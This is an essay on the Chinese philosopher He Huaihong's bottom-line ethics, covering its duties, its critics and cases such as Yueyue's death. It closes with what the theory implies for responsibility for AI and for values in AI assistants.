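# He Huaihong's bottom-line ethics and minimal ethical limits on AI in China

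## What He Huaihong means by bottom-line ethics

Bottom-line ethics (底线伦理) is a theory of social morality that the Chinese philosopher He Huaihong (何怀宏) has advocated since the 1990s. It holds that a few basic duties, such as not killing, stealing or lying, bind everyone equally and come before any higher moral ideal. Society may insist on those duties, but each person may decide whether to aim for more, such as saintliness or a life of self-sacrifice.

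He Huaihong (He is the family name) is a professor of philosophy at Peking University. According to the Berggruen Institute's short profile, *Huaihong He*, he worked mainly on Western philosophy in the 1980s and produced ten major translations, including Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* and, as co-translator, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. In the 1990s he turned to ethical principles and Chinese social history, and his books since then include *A Theory of Conscience* (良心论). More recently he has worked on the ethics of high technology.

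When He began to argue for a moral minimum, revolutionary language had lost its hold on Chinese life and the market economy was growing fast. He described how politics and the market had affected morality in a 2015 talk at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The transcript, Brookings' *The Chinese Discourse on Moral Decay in the PRC* (2015), gives his words in an interpreter's English. He said that politics buried morality first, during a century in which China overturned its older values and adopted Soviet ones, and that the market economy then buried it again. Morality had no standing of its own in either period. He had made the point about politics more sharply in an essay that appears in English as the opening chapter of his book *Social Ethics in a Changing China*, Brookings' *New Principles* (2015). He wrote that the old ideology grew out of a theory of conquest,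 meaning revolution, and so never supplied the tools for governing a lasting state.

Other Chinese scholars were worried too. In *全球伦理* ("Global Ethics", 1999), He Guanghu (何光沪) wrote of an ethical crisis in both East and West and of a "moral slide" (道德滑坡), which he connected with the decline of traditional values and rapid social change. By 2015 the complaint had become a popular saying that China lost its faith with the Cultural Revolution and its morality with economic reform. Cheng Li, the moderator of He Huaihong's talk, repeated it to the audience.

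He Huaihong's own diagnosis is milder than the saying. He lists polluted rivers, contaminated food and greedy officials, and he dwells on the death of Yueyue, a two-year-old in Guangdong whom two vehicles ran over in 2011 while passers-by ignored her. Yet he denies that such cases amount to a moral collapse. He holds with Mencius, the Confucian philosopher, that all humans feel compassion, but he thinks the feeling has become too weak to govern conduct. At the Brookings event the political scientist Minxin Pei disputed even this milder diagnosis. He pointed to charitable donations of more than $13 billion in 2012, in a country that had started from nothing about 35 years before, and to volunteers who collected over a million coats a year for homeless people. Pei's figures are evidence against a general decline, but they reveal little about how strangers treat each other in the street. Bottom-line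 ethics does not depend on whether morals have declined, because it is a claim about what a society may demand of its members, and that claim could be right even in a society whose morals were improving.

### Few duties, and the same ones for everyone

In a June 2008 newspaper article, *从范美忠风波看道德底线问题* ("The question of the moral bottom line, seen from the Fan Meizhong affair"), He Huaihong (何怀宏) defines the moral bottom line as the duties that a person must perform and is criticized and condemned for neglecting. People admire acts above the line but can mostly forgive someone who does not perform them. His example is giving up one's life to save another's, which he calls noble and worth encouraging but unsuitable as a compulsory duty for all.

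The core of He Huaihong's bottom-line ethics is a set of old commandments that he finds in the moral codes of all civilizations: do not kill, do not rob, do not cheat. He also states them positively, as letting people live, live with dignity, and speak. He thinks a society should agree on the rest through discussion that is as broad and equal as possible.

The case that prompted the article shows how the definition works. Fan Meizhong, a schoolteacher, ran out of his classroom ahead of his students during the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, then published an essay defending what he had done. Online opinion turned almost unanimously against him. He Huaihong thinks that an ordinary company employee who ran would have drawn no moral blame, but that a teacher has some responsibility for protecting students, many of them minors, and Fan did almost nothing for them as he fled. The essay made matters worse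 because it turned an excuse for one act into a rule for future conduct.

Fan then debated a critic, Guo Songmin, on television, and afterwards more viewers sympathised with Fan. He Huaihong explains this by the same standard. Guo interrupted, called Fan a bastard and a beast, and at one point walked out, which broke the baseline duty to let others speak and meet them as equals. He Huaihong concludes that anyone making a moral criticism should judge the act, for which fairly clear standards exist, and be slow to condemn the person.

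In this article, He Huaihong counts some help to people in danger as a baseline duty, so the minimum is more than a set of prohibitions. He also counts the basic requirements of each profession, which differ from one job to another. A person may therefore owe many duties even though the universal core is small. Fan failed in his professional duty, which bottom-line ethics would not cover if it meant only "do not kill, steal or lie."

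The duties also bind everyone equally. In the Brookings talk, He said that people in traditional China expected officials, but not ordinary people, to live like saints or sages. In his view, a society that is moving toward equality in other respects should have equal moral expectations too. Cheng Li told him that he found the term "minimum moral standards" (道德底线) a little confusing, and asked whether He had lowered the standard because officials were so bad. He did not answer directly and spoke mainly about the need for just institutions. His earlier remarks imply that the compulsory standard does come down from sagehood for officials, but rises for everyone else from very little to a definite set of duties.

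He Huaihong argues that a society's ethics and laws should attend to these basic obligations before the highest values, for the sake of "preventing the worst things from happening". In the same passage, he wondered whether China's leader Xi Jinping was thinking along similar lines in his remarks about minimum standards. However, bottom-line thinking (底线思维), the leadership's phrase for preparing for the worst outcome, is a method of managing risk and not a moral theory.

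Individuals remain free to set different priorities in their own lives. Someone may value holiness above all else, and He Huaihong welcomes this. But that person may not neglect the basic duties for the sake of the ideal, or require others to pursue it.

### Norms and values

This division of labour rests on a distinction between norms and values. Norms are rules of conduct that a society may demand of all its members. Values are the higher goods that a person may choose to pursue, including beliefs, ways of life and what He calls ultimate concerns. He traces the distinction to Immanuel Kant, who made a similar one in different terms. Kant held that duty binds every rational being, whatever that being wants, but that people's ideas of happiness vary too much to yield a common law.

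He also describes the contrast as one between the right and the good. When Cheng Li asked how minimum moral standards relate to universal values, He answered that he did not think anyone could now give a completely universal account of what is good. But universal principles for telling right from wrong seemed to him within reach, because they concern behaviour. He acknowledged that ordinary speech blurs the distinction, since people often call justice itself a value. He added that even the most basic norms take a somewhat different form in each culture, so he expects cultures to share the content of these norms but not the wording.

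In the Brookings chapter, He Huaihong derives concrete norms from the duties people have simply because they are persons. These duties allow no ranking of one person above another, so the basic requirement of what is right must be equal treatment, at least in a few fundamental respects. He reads the Confucian golden rule, not doing to others what you would not have done to yourself, as a statement of this equality. From the rule he derives the directive to treat people as people, and from that directive he derives prohibitions on killing, stealing, lying, and sexual violence.

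This equality is limited. In the same pages, he accepts that people will differ in power, money and status, but he rules out any difference in who must keep the basic rules and who enjoys their protection.

### The new principles

In the chapter that contains this derivation, He Huaihong tries to restate social ethics in Confucian vocabulary. He published the Chinese original in the journal *Morality and Civilization* in 2012. Its title term, new principles (新纲常), reuses the old phrase for the "three guidelines and five constants" at the core of Confucian morality. Under the old guidelines, the ruler set the standard for the subject, the father for the son and the husband for the wife. Chinese reformers attacked these rules for most of a century as the chief obstacle to progress. He Huaihong thinks the attack went too far because he believes the guidelines and constants held Chinese civilization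 together. He looks for more basic principles underneath them, such as protecting human life through social order.

His first new guideline is "the people set guidelines for the government" (民为政纲). It reverses the old rule about ruler and subject, so that those who govern must answer to the governed. He insists on distinguishing the two groups in theory because a small group always does the daily work of ruling, even in a democracy, and a leader can cover a tyranny by claiming that the people as a whole are in charge. The guideline can be met at two levels. At the basic level, officials concern themselves with living standards and respond to the popular will. The higher level is constitutional democracy under the rule of law, in which citizens can monitor their rulers and peacefully choose and replace them.

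The second guideline, "Rightness sets guidelines for human beings" (义为人纲), is the closest of the new principles to bottom-line ethics. It applies to everyone, officials included, and contains the golden rule and the four prohibitions. The first guideline imposes duties on a minority because of the power they hold, so it is a kind of large-scale professional ethics. A third guideline extends human responsibility to all things in nature.

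He presents only part of the scheme as a minimum. It includes five virtues from the classics and five relationships, among them the relationship between strangers, which was missing from the old Confucian list. It also has a separate tier of beliefs: reverence for heaven, closeness to the earth, love of country, honour for family and respect for teachers. These beliefs are values, while the rest of the scheme consists of norms. He writes that the beliefs vary from person to person and do not directly prescribe conduct, although they can strengthen a sense of duty. He calls the guidelines and constants "the inviolable core". He himself connected the scheme with his older idea at Brookings, where he presented minimum moral standards as one of three themes from the book.

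He wanted charities and other civic organisations to cultivate morality from below, and he did not offer the new principles as an official creed. When asked about the 12 core socialist values the government was then promoting, he said he was sceptical of what slogans could do, and that even as an ethicist he could not remember all eight items of an earlier official list.

### Four neighbouring theories

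Several Western thinkers have also looked for a morality minimal enough for people to share, though the resemblances can mislead. The theologian Hans Küng's global ethic is the closest in content. Zhao Dunhua (赵敦华) recounts in *关于普遍伦理的可能性条件的元伦理学考察*, an essay on whether a universal ethics is possible, that Küng launched the idea in a 1990 book and drafted a declaration for representatives of the world's religions to sign; a meeting on universal ethics followed in Beijing in 1998. The 1993 declaration demands humane treatment for every human being, appeals to the golden rule, and gives four directives against killing, stealing, lying and sexual abuse. He Huaihong's derivation has nearly the same parts in nearly the same order.

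Küng looked for common ground among existing traditions, and in a later Beijing lecture, *Traditional Chinese Ethic as a Basis for a Global Ethic*, he proposed China's tradition as one source. He Huaihong cites agreement among traditions as evidence, but he derives the duties from the equal standing of persons. The difference matters because an ethic can be global in the geographical sense without being universal in the philosopher's sense, as Zhai Zhenming (翟振明) points out in *为何全球伦理不是普遍伦理* ("Why global ethics is not universal ethics").

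Rawls, whom He Huaihong helped to translate, described an "overlapping consensus" in *Political Liberalism* (1993), in which citizens with different religions and philosophies endorse the same political conception of justice for society's main institutions, each for their own reasons. He Huaihong shares Rawls's priority of the right over the good, but his baseline governs how individuals behave toward each other as well as how institutions treat them. He Huaihong also believes that the principles of this baseline are permanent moral truths, whereas Rawls deliberately leaves open whether the principles of his political conception are.

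Michael Walzer, in *Thick and Thin* (1994), contrasted the "thick" morality of a particular culture, with its history and detail, with the "thin" set of demands that people can recognise across cultures. For Walzer, the thick morality comes first, and people abstract the thin one from it, usually in a crisis. He Huaihong, by contrast, makes the minimum the foundation. His remark that every culture expresses the basic norms in its own way brings him a little nearer to Walzer, but he still speaks of eternal principles beneath the local codes.

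The French philosopher Ruwen Ogien defended a "minimal ethics" of not harming others in *L'éthique aujourd'hui* (2007). Ogien considered what people do to themselves morally indifferent, and he objected to moral theories that tell people how to live. He Huaihong's minimum is more demanding, since it includes some help to people in danger and the duties of one's profession. He Huaihong also recommends virtues and beliefs above the minimum, whereas Ogien wanted moral theory to stop at the minimum.

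## The argument for a minimal morality and the objections to it

He Huaihong does not set out his case for bottom-line ethics in numbered steps, but his essays and talks contain four premises and a conclusion:

1. In a society of equals, a compulsory moral standard must be one that everyone can meet.
2. People disagree about the highest goods.
3. Some acts, such as killing innocent people, can never be justified, and every civilization, religion and legal code condemns them.
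4. A society's first task is to prevent the worst.

Therefore basic duties take precedence over higher ideals in public life.

Equality means that society cannot require people to be saints, and it cannot impose one way of life because people disagree about the good. The standard that remains forbids the acts that everyone condemns. Someone could accept all this and still want society to put most of its moral effort into encouraging excellence, so the argument also needs the premise about preventing the worst.

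He Huaihong stated the premise about equality in his 2015 Brookings talk, saying that modern ethics should address everyone and that everyone should be able to live up to it. The premise about disagreement rests on his remark in the same talk that nobody can now give a universal account of the good, and on his observation in the Brookings chapter that people rank the traditional beliefs differently and that some people lack some of them. He also writes in the chapter that human psychology itself rebels against the killing of innocents, and that the same basic rules appear in every civilization. The priority of preventing the worst comes from the talk, though he gives a reason for it in the chapter.

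### Standards that everyone can meet

Wang Zhengping (王正平), in *论底线师德* ("On the moral bottom line for teachers"), quotes a scholar who ties bottom-line ethics to the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The scholar adds that the test is what the great majority of people can do, not what a moral elite can do.

But ability alone is too weak a test. Most people are physically able to give up their lives for someone else, and He Huaihong still refuses to make that a duty. He must mean what people can do without more sacrifice than others may fairly demand of them. But the burden of the same duty varies from person to person. A ban on stealing is much harder on a hungry parent than on a rich man. His critics have not pressed this difficulty, and he has a partial answer to it. He writes that society must show special concern for the disadvantaged,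 so that everyone can live with dignity. Equal duties are then fair only where institutions keep people from desperate choices.

He Xuelian (何雪莲), an education researcher at the Communication University of China, doubts that people will keep even modest duties when it puts them at a disadvantage. In *底线伦理·幸福·感性智慧* ("Bottom-line ethics, happiness, perceptual wisdom", 2008), she writes that if honest people always lose, others will learn that "honesty" is another word for losing. She thinks most people's morality has only ever been enough to resist small temptations. Her subject is moral education, and she does not name He Huaihong. He Huaihong would agree with much of her argument, since he told the Brookings audience that just institutions would achieve more than dismissing corrupt officials one by one.

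### Disagreement about right and wrong

In a 1994 review of *Political Liberalism*, the American philosopher Michael Sandel objected to Rawls that people disagree about what is right as well as about what is good. The objection applies equally to He Huaihong. Citizens quarrel over abortion or the distribution of wealth as persistently as over religion. If disagreement rules out the good as a basis for public demands, it seems to rule out much of the right too.

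He Huaihong replies by keeping the undisputed part of the right very small and leaving the rest to public discussion. In his 2008 article on the Fan Meizhong affair, he adds that this discussion must itself respect the bottom line. People must let one another speak as equals before they can settle anything else, so that duty cannot be a product of the discussion, and he sensibly places it in the undisputed core. This protects his theory from Sandel's objection only on questions the core covers. On abortion, the theory provides a way to conduct the argument but no answer.

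Yunxiang Yan, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, raised a related doubt at the Brookings event. Yan described rural Chinese women who went to work in cities, saw other ways of living and divorced their husbands. Many people called this a rural moral crisis, and Yan asked from whose perspective it was a crisis. He thought nearly all efforts at moral reform in China aimed at a new consensus that everyone would follow, that modern conditions made such a consensus very unlikely, and that pursuing it would start a cultural war. The objection is stronger against He Huaihong's new principles, with their five traditional beliefs, than against the baseline duties, because a society can forbid lying and sexual violence without deciding whether those women did wrong.

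### What agreement across cultures can prove

The premise about universally condemned acts contains two claims, one about what is wrong and one about what people everywhere believe. Zhai Zhenming, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, argues that the second cannot support the first. In any place and period, he says, most people may hold a moral belief that has no good grounds, so philosophers have to test a shared rule by reason rather than by counting its supporters. He directs this argument at Küng's global ethic and at the Chinese philosopher Wan Junren, who wanted to build a universal ethics from existing moral cultures. Zhai adds that if the world's religions already agree, nobody needs Küng's declaration, and if they do not, it cannot bind those who never agreed.

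Zhai's argument succeeds only in part against He Huaihong. It applies to his remark that human psychology rebels against killing innocents, because this is another fact about people and leaves the same gap between what they feel and what they ought to do. But He Huaihong also derives the prohibitions from the equal standing of persons. In the Brookings chapter, he grounds that standing in what separates humans from other animals. Mencius called this virtue, while Kant and Rawls identified it with reason and a sense of justice. This is the kind of argument Zhai wants, though He Huaihong only sketches it.

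The derivation also creates a difficulty that Zhai does not raise. He Huaihong credits ancient Chinese thinkers with the idea of an equal right to life, but acknowledges that they did not require equality before the law, which he calls a modern idea. The agreement of civilizations may therefore support the prohibition on killing, but not the equality from which he derives it. His philosophical argument for equality must succeed without historical support.

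Shared rules also hide disagreement about what they mean. Zhao Dunhua, a philosopher at Peking University, argues in his essay on universal ethics that the more general a moral formula is, the more its interpretations diverge. His examples are human rights and democracy, which everyone discusses but each party understands differently. He also asks what people learn when someone presents "do not kill" as the ethics of a new age. Zhao is writing about global ethics, but his point closely fits He Huaihong's wording, because most of the dispute is about who counts as innocent. Tang dynasty officials, for instance, condemned murder but enforced a legal code under which the penalty for plotting rebellion included death for the rebel's father and for his sons aged sixteen or over, whatever they had done.

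He Huaihong accepts that his principles are incomplete and considers this a strength. He writes that they are universal because they leave room for interpretation and judgment. This is a fair defence for clear cases. No serious moral tradition permits killing a stranger for his shoes, and a society benefits from agreeing on such cases. But the defence fails when people dispute how to interpret a principle, as they do with capital punishment.

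Li Chenyang (李晨阳), a philosopher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, identifies another source of variation in *文化传统的价值组合配置刍论* (2013), an essay on how cultural traditions configure their values. He argues that cultures share similar or identical basic values but weigh them differently when they conflict. For example, two societies may both value honesty and loyalty, but only one may excuse a lie told to protect a friend. Li thinks this allows a moderate universalism and a moderate relativism at once. His argument complicates He Huaihong's conclusion that minimal duties take precedence, because cultures that share those duties may not all rank them above everything else.

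Philosophers are still looking for a shared minimum. *Formulating a Minimalist Morality for a New Planetary Order* (Ames, Lim and Yang, 2025) collects attempts to find one, drawing on Confucian, Buddhist, Islamic, Ubuntu and other traditions to move beyond liberal versions. This suggests that the minimum is less settled than He Huaihong's phrase "every civilization" implies.

### Preventing the worst

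He Huaihong puts prevention first because some losses are permanent. He cites the *Guanzi*, an ancient collection of writings on government, which lists four virtues that hold up a state: ritual, rightness, integrity and a sense of shame. A state that loses one becomes unstable but can recover, whereas losing all four destroys it permanently. He thinks China came close to that point many times in the past century, and that reformers must therefore decide what to rescue first.

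Taken alone, this reasoning could justify the acts that He Huaihong most wants to forbid. A government that fears chaos could claim that it must lie to the public or imprison innocent people to prevent it. None of the Chinese critics discussed here raises this objection, but it is serious, because the argument combines a goal (prevent the worst) with absolute prohibitions (never kill the innocent), and the two can conflict.

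His best answer is that killing innocents is "never" justified, even to prevent a collapse, so the prohibition limits the means a government may use. His argument against lying is more practical, that a government cannot act effectively if the public does not believe it. This gives a ruler less reason to be honest, since a ruler may expect nobody to discover the lie. He also noticed that it matters who defines the danger. When he suggested in the Brookings talk that the anti-corruption campaign might put minimum standards into practice, he added that the leaders who warned of the country's ruin spoke from a standpoint that treats party and country as one.

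### Rising above the minimum, and keeping to it

People who constantly hear about a moral minimum may conclude that meeting it is enough. He Xuelian comes close to this objection in her essay on moral education. She regards the retreat to bottom-line ethics as a symptom of a modern habit of replacing moral criticism with regulations. This retreat leaves what she calls an ethical wasteland between the basic rules and spiritual belief, and she asks how adults can send a child into the world with only basic rules. She would keep the rules, which she compares to the foundations of a house, but she wants schools to build on them by having students argue about hard questions, such as why an honest remark can be offensive or how good intentions come to serve violence.

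He Huaihong can accept nearly all of this. He argues that basic duties come first, not that they are enough, and a school may teach many things that a society may not compel. But his distinction does not remove the danger, because a government that enforces only the minimum may in time fund and praise only the minimum. Neither writer offers evidence on whether this happens.

A more damaging objection is that people may be unable to keep even the basic duties without good character. Sun Meitang (孙美堂), in *耻感、罪感和底线伦理* ("Shame, guilt and bottom-line ethics"), describes the fading of shame and guilt as an important feature of the collapse of bottom-line ethics. He writes that people without shame will do anything and people without guilt fear nothing. If he is right, getting people to obey a list of prohibitions depends on shame and guilt, which the prohibitions cannot produce.

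He Huaihong's answer comes from Mencius, who argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity. Mencius concluded that all people have four sources of goodness, and He Huaihong uses them in the Brookings chapter to explain the classical virtues:

- Compassion is the source of benevolence, which in practice means treating people as people.
- Shame and dislike of evil are the source of rightness. He Huaihong links this virtue to justice and courage, and notes that for some people such negative feelings are stronger motives than compassion.
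- Modesty and a willingness to give way are the source of ritual, which he interprets as courtesy and self-restraint.
- The ability to tell right from wrong is the source of wisdom, which includes judgment in particular cases as well as knowledge of rules.

Faithfulness, the fifth virtue, has no separate source in this scheme. It is present in the other four as sincerity in what people say and reliability in what they do.

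The sources make the basic duties possible for everyone, but they do not make compliance automatic. In his 2008 article, He Huaihong considers whether Fan Meizhong merely ran on instinct. He replies that even unthinking reactions reflect a person's ordinary views and habits, and that people need daily training to act rightly in an emergency. So the morality that society may demand is small, but sustaining it takes a good deal of upbringing, and enforcement alone cannot secure it. This is consistent as long as families, schools and civic groups cultivate the virtues and society compels only the conduct.

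### Strangers and family

Confucian ethics traditionally holds that people owe more to their parents and kin than to anyone else. Varrall (2017), in *Why altruism is risky in China*, blamed such a system, together with a lack of trust, for the death of a woman in Henan province. A car hit her, passers-by ignored her as she lay in the road, and a second car killed her. Yan likewise thought that learning how to treat strangers has been the hardest moral change for the Chinese, who once lived mainly among people they knew.

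In He Huaihong's account of five relationships, people owe strangers fair and equal treatment, and owe family and friends closeness, which he regards as something warmer than doing right. A mother may therefore love her own child more than other children, provided that she does not harm or cheat the others for its sake. Equal basic duties do not require equal love, so his view is also not undermined by He Xuelian's remark that the universal love taught by Mozi, an early rival of the Confucians, is out of most people's reach.

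The separation fails when loyalty requires doing wrong. In the *Analects*, a nobleman boasts to Confucius of a man who testified that his own father had stolen a sheep. Confucius answers that where he comes from, fathers cover for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that uprightness is found in this. If covering for a father means lying to a magistrate, Confucius's answer conflicts with He Huaihong's ban on lying. He Huaihong does not address this case when he sets out the new principles, but the priority he gives to basic duties suggests that the son should not lie. His theory departs from Confucius here, though it uses Confucian vocabulary.

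### The death of Yueyue

Yueyue's death is the hardest case for the theory, because the people who walked past her did not kill, rob or deceive anyone. The accident happened in a market in Foshan on 13 October 2011. About 18 people passed her, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China and 'uncommon' acts of goodness*, though He Huaihong writes of dozens. Chen Xianmei, a 57-year-old trash collector, then moved the child out of the way of traffic and raised the alarm (Hewitt 2011, *China debates its "moral compass"*). Yueyue died a few days later.

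The drivers clearly violated any version of the minimum. In 2008, He Huaihong distinguished between giving some help, which everyone owes, and sacrificing one's life, which nobody owes. By this standard, the passers-by deserve blame for neglecting a baseline duty, not just for lacking a virtue, because calling an ambulance or stopping traffic would have required very little of them. Chen, by the same standard, did what a decent society may expect of everyone.

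Fear of being blamed for helping complicates this verdict. He Huaihong opened his 2015 Brookings talk by describing a bus ride in Beijing on which young people gave up their seats for him. He wondered whether they would also help an elderly person who had fallen. Many people in China no longer dared to, he said, because the helper might end up paying the medical bills and some elderly people faked injuries to extort money. He asked whether the elderly had become bad or the bad had grown old, and he left the question open. In a commentary titled *"谁还敢再做好人"是道德撒娇*, Cao Lin (曹林) discusses a student's account of such a case. A woman fell about a metre from the student and four classmates, and when the student reached out to help her, she seized one of the group and shouted that he had tripped her. In the title, Cao dismisses the familiar response, "who still dares to be good?", as a kind of moral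 sulking.

Cao is right that the duty remains despite the risk, but on He Huaihong's own principles the risk may change what the duty requires. An act can be compulsory only if people can perform it without an unreasonable burden. Someone who fears a false accusation can still telephone for help or call over a witness before touching the injured person. The fear is an even weaker excuse in Yueyue's case, because a passer-by could have shouted for help without going near her.

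A baseline duty to rescue is harder to fulfil than a duty not to kill, because a person can refrain from killing anyone but cannot help everyone in danger. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that if we must wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, we must also give heavily to save distant strangers from famine. He Huaihong has not set a limit on the duty to rescue. Without one, perhaps based on nearness or urgency, his minimum will grow into the demanding morality he set out to avoid.

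The duty to rescue also fits poorly with his appeal to every legal code. In *拿什么救助生命，道德还是法律？* ("What will save lives, morality or law?"), a newspaper discussion published two weeks after the accident, the lawyer Xu Zongxin (徐宗新) explained that Chinese criminal law punished a failure to act only when the person had a legal duty or had created the danger. Bystanders had no such duty. Germany and France punish people who withhold help they could safely give, but common-law countries generally do not. Without universal agreement, the duty has to rest on the golden rule, since anyone lying in the road would want help.

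Calling rescue a mere virtue would avoid both problems but raise more serious ones. He Huaihong says that people can mostly forgive someone who omits a virtuous act, yet he lists Yueyue's death among the shames of Chinese society. A minimal morality under which the passers-by did nothing wrong would also fit poorly with the aim of preventing the worst, which was happening in front of them.

Xu's proposal suggests where a limit might lie. He thought the duty to help was heavy when help could still save a life and light when the victim was beyond saving, and he wanted criminal penalties in the first situation. He Huaihong's theory does not require penalties, because people can condemn a wrong that the law does not punish. But the law can make helping less risky. Article 184 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, frees people who volunteer emergency help from civil liability for harm they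 cause to the person they are helping, such as a broken rib. It offers less protection to a rescuer whom the injured person accuses of causing the fall, as He Huaihong's young passengers had reason to fear.

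## What He's ethics implies for artificial intelligence

He Huaihong was a fellow at the Berggruen Institute's China Center in 2019–2020 and contributed a chapter to the institute's book on AI and Chinese philosophy. According to the announcement of the book, *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the center began bringing Chinese AI scientists and philosophers together in late 2017. It asked them what ethical framework, if any, should govern relations between humans and machines, and which human values, if any, AI should have. The Chinese volume came out in March 2020 with 17 contributors, and its editor, Song Bing, published an English edition, *Intelligence and wisdom* (2021). He Huaihong titled his chapter in the Chinese volume 回到轴心时代思考人工智能 ("Think about Artificial Intelligence as if We're Back in the Axial Age"). The Axial Age is the philosopher Karl Jaspers's name for the period from about 800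 to 200 BCE, when Confucius, the Buddha and the Greek philosophers lived.

He Huaihong's other writings on the subject include the book 人类还有未来吗 ("Does humanity still have a future?") and essays on relations among people, things and machines (人物、人际与人机关系) and on whether the approaching "singularity", when machines would overtake human intelligence, is good news or bad (奇点临近：福音还是噩耗).

In the abstract of his article *Within the Limits of Human Nature* (2021), He Huaihong says that people's ability to control things has far outgrown their ability to control themselves, so the greatest dangers may come from humans. He thinks people can become better but doubts that everyone can improve without end. He calls endless progress in a single direction a modern myth, and he blames it for pushing high technology beyond what humans can control and high-minded morality beyond what they can bear. His bottom-line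 ethics likewise rejects requiring people to be saints.

He Huaihong suggests that people consider accepting a basic universal moral norm to restrain their conduct. He would also like them to care less about controlling things and satisfying physical desires, and more about the life of the spirit. He again separates the norm from the change in values, and the norm closely resembles bottom-line ethics. But the abstract mentions neither AI nor bottom-line ethics by name. It contains no rule against violence by machines and no view on whether machines should have values. Any conclusions about developers, assistants or vehicles are therefore inferred from his general theory rather than from a stated position on AI.

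### Who bears the duty

The Brookings chapter suggests how He Huaihong's theory would assign responsibility for machines. Its third guideline is "the living set guidelines for all things" (生为物纲), which he wrote with nature in mind. Under this guideline, only humans are moral agents, meaning only they can bear duties and answer for breaking them. They have duties regarding everything else, although a river or a forest has no duties to them.

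If AI systems belong among the "things", the ban on killing binds the engineers who build an armed drone, the officer who sends it out and the state that authorises its use, but not the drone itself. This is an inference, but it fits the 2021 abstract, in which He Huaihong proposes a norm to restrain "our conduct" (我们的行为). A rule inside the machine, such as an instruction never to fire at a person, is then like the safety catch on a gun, which people install to keep their own duty not to kill. When a catch fails, the blame falls on whoever designed, checked or handled the gun carelessly.

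He Huaihong's account of professional ethics gives developers additional duties. Fan Meizhong, the teacher who ran from the earthquake, owed his students more than a passer-by did. By the same reasoning, an engineer who builds a medical system owes its patients proper testing as well as the duties that everyone owes. States have a further duty under the first guideline, which requires those who govern to answer to the governed.

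Several people may contribute to the same harm. A survey by Hou Naizhen (侯乃禎, 2022), *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* ("On the current state of AI ethics research in China"), describes a distinction that the philosopher Duan Weiwen (段伟文) draws between responsibility for designing an artificial agent and responsibility for controlling it. For example, a hospital might use a well-designed diagnostic system on children even though its designers tested it only on adults and warned buyers of this. The hospital would then have failed the children, though the designers may have done nothing wrong.

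Li Jianhua (2024), in *Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence*, also argues that humans bear full responsibility for AI rather than merely sharing it. He reasons that robots may take part in social life through their programs, but that they lack self-awareness and cannot explain what they do. The claim about explanation is the weaker part of this argument, because language models now readily explain their own behaviour, though not always accurately.

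Other Chinese philosophers are willing to count some machines as moral agents. Yang Tongjin (杨通进, 2020), in *道德关怀范围的持续扩展* ("The continuing expansion of the scope of moral concern"), describes moral progress as extending concern from the family to all humans and, since the nineteenth century, to animals, plants and nature as a whole. He distinguishes moral agents from moral patients, whose treatment is a moral matter. In his account, robot ethics has extended both categories to robots. Wu Tongli (吴童立), whose argument Hou summarises, thinks an AI that can judge a situation independently and adapt rules to reach a decision has real autonomy and so deserves recognition as a moral agent.

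Whether He Huaihong can resist this argument depends on what he thinks gives humans their special standing. If it is virtue rooted in feeling, as in Mencius, machines seem to fall short. Fu Changzhen (付长珍), another philosopher in Hou's survey, argues that humans have a sense of responsibility grounded in empathy, whereas a robot's emotions are probably only reactions to situations. But if it is reason and a sense of justice, as in Kant and Rawls, a machine might one day qualify. Liu Yong'an (刘永安) would still exclude current AI because it lacks consciousness and cannot reflect on itself from a first-person view. His criterion is hard to apply because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine.

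Restricting moral agency to humans while the question remains open also has a practical benefit, because a company that could call its product a moral agent could blame the product instead of itself.

Denying that machines are agents does not settle how people may treat them. Dai Yibin (戴益斌), also in Hou's survey, argues that robots cannot be moral agents because they have no mental states, but that some could become moral patients, such as a care robot that has mastered language and looks after an elderly person. He Huaihong's third guideline allows for this possibility, because it gives humans duties regarding things that have no duties themselves.

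The guideline may still seem to conflict with the traditions it draws on. Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, writes that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not give humans a supreme position in the universe. She thinks this partly explains why AI has caused less panic in China than in the West. However, someone can deny that humans are the most important beings and still believe that only humans have duties. Song's conclusion is close to He Huaihong's view of technology. She writes that humans may be "the crux of the problem" and that they will not create morally sound AI unless they are ethically reflective themselves.

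### Limits on machines, or values for them

Participants in the Berggruen dialogues asked which values an AI should have. He Huaihong's distinction between norms and values suggests that developers should first build in a few prohibitions and leave the choice of higher goods to users. A company that built its own ranking of those goods into an assistant could be pressing one way of life on millions of people.

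The philosopher Wang Tian'en (王天恩) sees a similar difficulty. According to Hou, he argues that it is hard to decide what values a person should hold, and harder to decide which human values to instil in a machine. But Wang also finds theoretical and practical difficulties in building moral rules into AI. A short list of prohibitions avoids disagreement over the highest goods, but a machine still has to recognise a lie or a threat to life.

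An assistant also needs more than prohibitions to do its work. Someone choosing between two jobs needs advice that weighs money against time with family, and a rule against killing doesn't provide it. On He Huaihong's principles, the weights should come from the user. The developer will still have some influence, because the assistant has to suggest something even when the user has expressed no preference. An assistant that asks what matters to the user would follow those principles better than one that assumes, without saying so, that the higher salary is best.

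Developers can also limit what machines are able to do. Hou reports that Du Yanyong (杜严勇) proposed in 2016 that developers restrict the uses of AI and its level of intelligence, as well as design ethics into products. Such limits fit He Huaihong's fear of technology that humans cannot control. They also have a practical advantage over moral rules because they do not require the machine to judge correctly. For example, a drone without weapons cannot shoot the wrong person, even if it misidentifies someone.

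A general rule against violence by machines would go further than He's baseline duties, which forbid killing innocent people but do not rule out all force against an attacker. Someone who wants machines never to use force needs another premise, for instance that machines cannot reliably tell attackers from bystanders, or that people cannot keep control of armed machines. These are claims about technology, and the first could become false as machines improve.

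### A lie that would save a life

Developers who fully accept the baseline duties would still have more to decide. In an invented case, not one of He Huaihong's, a man tells his home voice assistant that he is about to kill his wife and asks whether she is in the house. She is upstairs, and the police cannot arrive in time. The assistant can prevent the killing only by lying, because the man will search the rooms and find her if it refuses to answer, but will leave if it tells him she has gone out.

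On a strict reading, the ban on killing does not require the lie, because the husband would be the killer. But He Huaihong's minimum also includes some help for people in danger. The developer deciding in advance how the assistant will respond must therefore choose between protecting a life and avoiding deception.

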